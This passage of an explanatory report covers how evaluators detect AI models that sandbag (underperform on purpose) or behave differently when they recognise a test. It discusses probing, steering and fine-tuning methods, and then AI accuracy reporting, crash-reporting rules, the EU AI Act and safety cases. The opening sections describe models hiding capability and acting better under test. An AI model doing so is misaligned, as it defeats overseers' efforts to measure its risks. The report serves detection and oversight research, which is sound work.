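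An evaluator could instead look for a sudden preference for certain answer letters. Cacioli thinks this is promising but notes that only one model showed the pattern, under one very explicit instruction, and that nobody knows how often honest models would trigger a false alarm. A more capable model might recognize the right answers from their content and avoid them. It would then show no preference for particular letters, although the below-chance test might start to work.

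### What evaluators can check besides the score

One way to check whether a model is holding back is to train it briefly on correct answers and test it again. A single worked example can show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, but it can teach very little chemistry. If accuracy on a chemistry test jumps from 30% to 80% after one example, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) audited models that a separate team had trained to underperform. They found that training on one correct example restored full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't holding back.

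A jump in the score therefore doesn't prove that the model was holding back, because it may have misunderstood the format. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the reason for the lower score matters less, because whoever decides on the safeguards needs to know what the model can do, and the higher score is the better guide to that. The method needs correct examples from the same kind of test, and it may work less well on a model that underperforms without anyone having trained it to.

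*Propensities Please* (2026) also uses further training, but its aim is to show that a model tends to underperform when it believes that oversight is effective. It notes that underperformance is hard to detect because the model's true ability may be unknown, so it doesn't try to prove that a model held back on a particular test. Evidence of such a tendency should lower confidence in all of the model's scores, but it can't be used to correct any of them.

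Comparing test results with real use exposed Volkswagen, and evaluators can do the same with an AI model. They can also give it the same tasks in two forms. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 of 1,000 tasks written like an exam and on 40 when the same tasks read like everyday requests. The gap of 3 percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Averaging all 2,000 results gives 2.5%, which hides the gap. The rewording has to leave the tasks' difficulty and harm unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. Using several different rewordings would make the result more convincing.

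Real use helps little in measuring a model's dangerous knowledge, because few people ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Conduct is difficult to measure because it requires judgment. An instrument can measure nitrogen oxide in a car's exhaust, but somebody has to decide whether a model deceived a user, and that grader may make different mistakes on tests than on real conversations.

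Finally, evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open models in three steps:

1. **Find a direction.** They recorded each model's activity, which is a long list of numbers, on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two gives a direction.
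2. **Score new prompts.** They measured how far the activity on a new prompt lies along that direction. A low score means that the prompt looks like a test to the model.
3. **Steer.** They pushed the activity along the direction while the model was answering and checked whether its answers changed.

The internal scores separated test questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But the models seldom mentioned a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it was aware of being tested. The scores also predicted those mentions poorly, and in most of the models they did no better than a random direction. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models along the score's direction, the models mentioned tests more often. The direction therefore has some influence on what a model writes, but the experiment doesn't show that it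 influences how safely a model behaves.

The scores might also reflect the format of the questions, since the tests came from benchmarks and the conversations from real users. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* is somewhat reassuring because it found an internal signal that did not depend on format, at least in models with 8 billion parameters or more. In the specially trained models of Montoya and colleagues, a signal learned from other kinds of task also worked on programming tasks, with an AUC of 0.81 in the main model and 0.71 in the smaller one. Even an AUC of 0.81 means that the signal ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order, so it is better suited to comparing groups of transcripts than to judging a single one.

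Steering may be the more useful tool, because it can indicate how the model would have behaved if it hadn't been aware of the test. When Hua and colleagues steered their specially trained model during a test, it behaved as it did in real use. They took the steering direction from the model before its extra training, so an evaluator wouldn't need to know what habit to look for. With a released model, however, there is no known answer to check the result against. Strong steering can also damage a model, and one that Heidari and colleagues studied began to return empty answers. An increase in misbehaviour is therefore convincing only if equally strong steering in a random direction doesn't cause it.

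Developers now report signs of test awareness in released models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. In June 2026 Anthropic described the rates of test awareness in a later model, Mythos 5, as significant and said the awareness was "not always verbalized".

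Outside evaluators often can't check whether a model is holding back or behaving differently under test. O'Brien argues that they lack the time and access to test leading models rigorously. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

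## What would a periodic report have to contain to count as evidence of safety?

A single accuracy figure takes little work to produce, and readers can compare it with last quarter's figure or another supplier's. It exposes a large general decline. It is also hard to hide, whereas a company that publishes fifty measures can put the three that improved in the summary and leave the bad ones deep in the report.

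### How good is the case for one figure?

If accuracy falls from 94% to 84% on every kind of case, even 200 checks a quarter will probably show it, because ten points is about six times the standard error of a 94% figure from a sample that size.

Cost is a weaker argument for publishing only one number, because most of the money goes on finding the true answers. Once somebody has checked 1,000 cases, it takes minutes to split the errors into misses and false alarms or to score one group separately. An organisation short of money has a reason to check fewer cases, but it can still publish these breakdowns.

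Comparisons of accuracy over time work as long as nobody changes which cases count or how to score them. Comparisons between suppliers are riskier, because accuracy also depends on the base rate. A model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% is 95% accurate at a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease and 88% accurate where 20% do. If two suppliers report equally good models from different hospitals, a buyer could easily prefer the one with the higher figure.

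If a report tracks 50 measures, about 25 will rise by chance even if nothing has changed since last quarter, and at least one of those rises will probably look statistically significant.

But the author of a single figure has choices too. ShotSpotter's contractual performance rate was one number, and false alarms raised it. Or suppose a company sends the hardest 5% of cases to human experts and stops counting them. If the model was right on 60% of those, its accuracy rises from 94% to 95.8% without any improvement in the model. (The change may still be good for the people concerned.)

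In both cases, the author is free to choose what looks best. Fixing a short list of measures before the quarter begins, and printing all of them whatever the results, removes most of that freedom. The report can still put one headline figure at the top.

### From "94% accurate" to a useful report

Suppose a chain of clinics uses a model to flag possible melanomas in photographs of moles. Flagged patients see a dermatologist. The others get a message saying they don't need an appointment. The supplier reports that the model was 94% accurate this quarter.

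The report would first have to add the number of cases and the uncertainty. The model examined 20,000 photographs and the supplier counted 1,200 errors, so its accuracy was 94%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points either way. With 200 photographs, the margin would have been more than three points either way.

The report would also have to give the share of cases with known outcomes, which here is under 7%. Dermatologists saw the 1,300 flagged patients and found 150 melanomas. Another 50 patients came back on their own and turned out to have melanomas that the model had missed. The supplier counted the remaining 18,650 photographs as correct.

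To find out how many of those patients are really healthy, the clinics invite a random tenth of all unflagged patients to see a dermatologist, who finds 15 melanomas among 1,870 people. This suggests that the model missed about 150 melanomas rather than 50, so its estimated sensitivity falls from 75% to 50%, with a plausible range of 38% to 64%. Accuracy falls only from 94.0% to 93.5%, but this is still outside the supplier's margin of error, which allowed for chance but not for missing outcomes.

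The report then counts the two kinds of error separately and weights them by the harm they do. Suppose the clinics decide that a missed melanoma is 50 times as harmful as a needless appointment.

| | Missed melanomas (estimated) | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 100 | 1,400 | 92.5% | 6,400 |
| This quarter | 150 | 1,150 | 93.5% | 8,650 |

Accuracy rose by one percentage point while harm rose by 35%. The ratio of 50 is debatable, but this quarter is worse at any ratio above 5, which readers can work out if the report gives the counts. The evidence that misses rose is weak, though, because the random check found 15 melanomas this quarter and 10 last quarter, and that difference could easily be chance.

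The clinics had also decided in advance to score photographs that patients take at home as a separate slice, and there were 2,000 of these. A tenth of the unflagged ones would have contained only about four melanomas, so the clinics checked half of them and found 20, which suggests about 40 misses. The model had caught ten, so its sensitivity on home photographs is about 20%, compared with 56% on the rest. Its accuracy on them is still 95.5%, which is above average, because most moles are harmless and the model rarely flags these photographs. If the clinics had reported only accuracy for each slice, the group with the lowest sensitivity would have appeared to be the one the model handled best.

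The clinics use the wait between photograph and diagnosis as their tail measure. Among the 200 patients diagnosed without the extra checks, the average wait was 3.5 weeks, but it was 11 weeks for the 10% who waited longest. The longest waits are those of people whose melanomas nobody has found yet, so later reports have to update this figure.

To help detect shift, the report gives the share of photographs flagged each week, which can be counted without knowing the outcomes. The share was 8% for the first six weeks, the same as last quarter, and 5.2% for the last seven, so something changed in week seven.

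The report also describes each serious incident. One woman sent three photographs of the same mole over eight weeks. The model flagged none of them, and each time she got the automatic message. When she saw a doctor, the cancer had spread. Her case adds three errors among 20,000 photographs, but it shows a fault that the other measures don't cover, because nobody had thought about patients who keep sending pictures out of worry. The clinics can now give such patients an appointment whatever the model's output.

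Finally, the list of changes to the model shows that in week seven the supplier installed a version with a higher threshold, to reduce false alarms. This explains the fall in flags and makes it much more likely that the rise in misses is real. The quarterly figures therefore average two versions, which the clinics should score separately.

Each addition has a cost, and a supplier who wants to look good can find a way round it.

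| Addition | Danger it can reveal | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases and uncertainty | A change that is only chance | Almost nothing | Count repeat photographs of one mole as independent cases |
| Share with known outcomes | Misses that nobody looked for | 1,870 extra appointments | Check mainly low-risk patients |
| Error costs | Fewer false alarms at the price of more misses | An argument about the weights | Choose the weights after seeing the results |
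| Slices fixed in advance | Failure on one group | Extra checks in small groups | Merge a failing group with a larger one |
| Tail measure | A few very long delays | Months of follow-up | Stop counting before the slowest cases arrive |
| Signs of shift | A change partway through the quarter | Some false alarms to investigate | Set the alarm so high that it never goes off |
| Serious incidents | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Investigators' time and some loss of privacy | Define "serious" narrowly or blame the user |
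| Changes to the model | An average of two different versions | A careful log, and fewer cases per version | Call a new version "maintenance" |

The checks on unflagged patients take the most appointments, about 2,650 including the extra home photographs, which is twice as many as the model's own flags take. The clinics could spread the checks over a year, but this would delay any warning. They could also concentrate on photographs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common, as long as they still check some of the others and weight the results accordingly. The checks also benefit the patients whose cancers they find.

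Even this longer report is mostly about whether the model gives right answers. Rao and colleagues call this functionality, one of the six kinds of monitoring they list. The other five cover infrastructure, the people who use the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. For a language model that may recognise when it is being tested, the report should also show test results alongside results from real use.

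### Reports after a crash

The woman with the three photographs shouldn't have to wait until the end of the quarter for someone to investigate. Some failures need a report as soon as they happen. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes within five days of learning about them. The order covers self-driving cars and "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while the human driver stays fully engaged.

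The five-day deadline applies if somebody died or went to hospital, if an air bag inflated, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars it also applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars, generally those with more than $1,000 of damage, go into a report due by the 15th of the following month. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

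The best feature of the order is that a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, whether or not the company thinks its software was to blame. The reporting deadline also starts to run when the company learns of a crash from a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. Makers of medical devices have much more room for judgment, because their duty to report depends on whether the device is linked to the injury.

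But crash reports, like reports about medical devices, lack a denominator. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive. If a company files no reports, it may have had no crashes, hardly driven, or failed to report its crashes. A scheduled report can fill this gap by giving the miles driven and listing every crash report from the same period, so readers can check one against the other.

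Changes to which crashes must be reported also affect the counts. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* notes that since the 2025 revision, a Level 2 crash no longer needs a report just because the car was towed. A fall in reported Level 2 crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rule rather than better software.

### Letting outsiders see the records

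NHTSA publishes most of what companies report about crashes, but a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. The agency can refuse. If it agrees, it still has the information, but outsiders can't tell whether the crash followed an update, whether the car was outside the conditions it was designed for, or how the crash happened.

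Independent access to data matters for scheduled reports too. An outsider with the clinics' individual records could have discovered that the supplier had counted 18,650 unchecked photographs as correct. The outsider could also choose their own slices and recalculate the figures for each version. Re-checking a small sample can be enough to reveal errors. If 1% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, an auditor who re-checks 300 random cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

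An auditor can't re-check cases that never entered the records. For the mole model, a regional cancer registry would help, because it also lists melanomas that other doctors diagnosed. Medical records are private, and suppliers have legitimate trade secrets, so auditors may have to work on the clinics' own computers and publish only totals. Even an audit with these limits is much better than trusting the supplier's summary.

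### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets credit, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The mole model would probably belong to the second group.

Article 15, in the European Commission's published text, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum and names no metric. A European standard on accuracy and robustness was meant to help, but it was still in development when AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, published its *Robustness guideline* for companies.

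Besides a percentage, the instructions required by Article 13 must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance. They must also give results for particular groups of people "when appropriate", which gives providers a lot of room to omit them.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system after sale by systematically collecting and analysing data on how it performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Banks and device makers can build this into monitoring they already do. The article doesn't require providers to report quarterly or publish what they find.

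Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and providers report injuries under the existing device rules.

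Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that requirements such as Article 15 can be limited there.

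The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are less clear. The amendment did not postpone the chapter they are in, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the two articles have hardly anything to apply to yet. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the duty to report incidents begins on the later dates, in 2027 and 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates for the high-risk rules in general. Companies will probably treat these later dates as the start of their duties. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before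 the first of those dates.

Older systems get a larger exemption. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption is understandable for products already in use, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

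Once the Act applies, it will require several of the additions in the mole report, including known limits, planned changes and serious incidents. None of these four articles mentions a margin of error or the share of cases with known outcomes. A supplier could presumably still declare "94% accurate" as its metric if it also gave the other information.

The amendment lets the Commission's AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its data and question its staff. These powers mainly cover products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They don't extend to AI in medical devices, so national authorities would still oversee the mole model.

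### Figures as part of a safety case

Good measures in a report don't by themselves show whether a product is safe enough. Engineers in fields such as aviation answer that question with a safety case, which *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

The argument breaks one main claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses "safety performance indicators" to connect these claims to data from real use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) defines such an indicator as a metric with a threshold, where the claim depends on which side of the threshold the metric falls.

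For the mole model, the main claim might be that patients are at least as safe as they were when a nurse decided who should see a dermatologist. The clinics could support it with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Threshold | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The model catches most melanomas | Sensitivity of at least 70% | 50% (38% to 64%) |
| It works on home photographs | Sensitivity within 10 points of the rest | 36 points lower |
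| Patients with a missed melanoma are soon found | Slowest 10% wait under 8 weeks on average | 11 weeks so far |
| Dermatologists can see everyone flagged | At most 150 flags a week | 100 |

Only the last claim still holds. The clinics checked few cases, but even the top of the plausible range for sensitivity is below 70%, so they don't need more data before acting. The dermatologists have time for more patients, so the clinics could go back to the old threshold. They could also send every home photograph to a person until the model improves. When the model was described as "94% accurate", nobody had decided beforehand which accuracy figure would be a reason to act.

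An out-of-date safety case can be as misleading as an old accuracy figure. Denney and Pai therefore propose linking measurements of safety in use directly to the parts of the case that depend on them (*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, 2024). With those links, the new version in week seven would have reopened the first claim in the clinics' safety case immediately, before the quarterly figures were available.

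Safety cases also have weaknesses. The people who write one usually want to sell or use the product, so they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. They can also set thresholds so lenient that no plausible result would cross them. And a case can't include a threshold for a danger nobody has thought of, so the clinics still need to investigate incidents one by one.

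The main claim can also be too modest. Koopman notes that the car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which in his view means only that a product isn't dangerous enough to recall. If the clinics had claimed no more than that, the mole model might have passed with a sensitivity of 50%. People other than the supplier, ideally including doctors and patients, should therefore help choose the claim and its thresholds before the first results come in.
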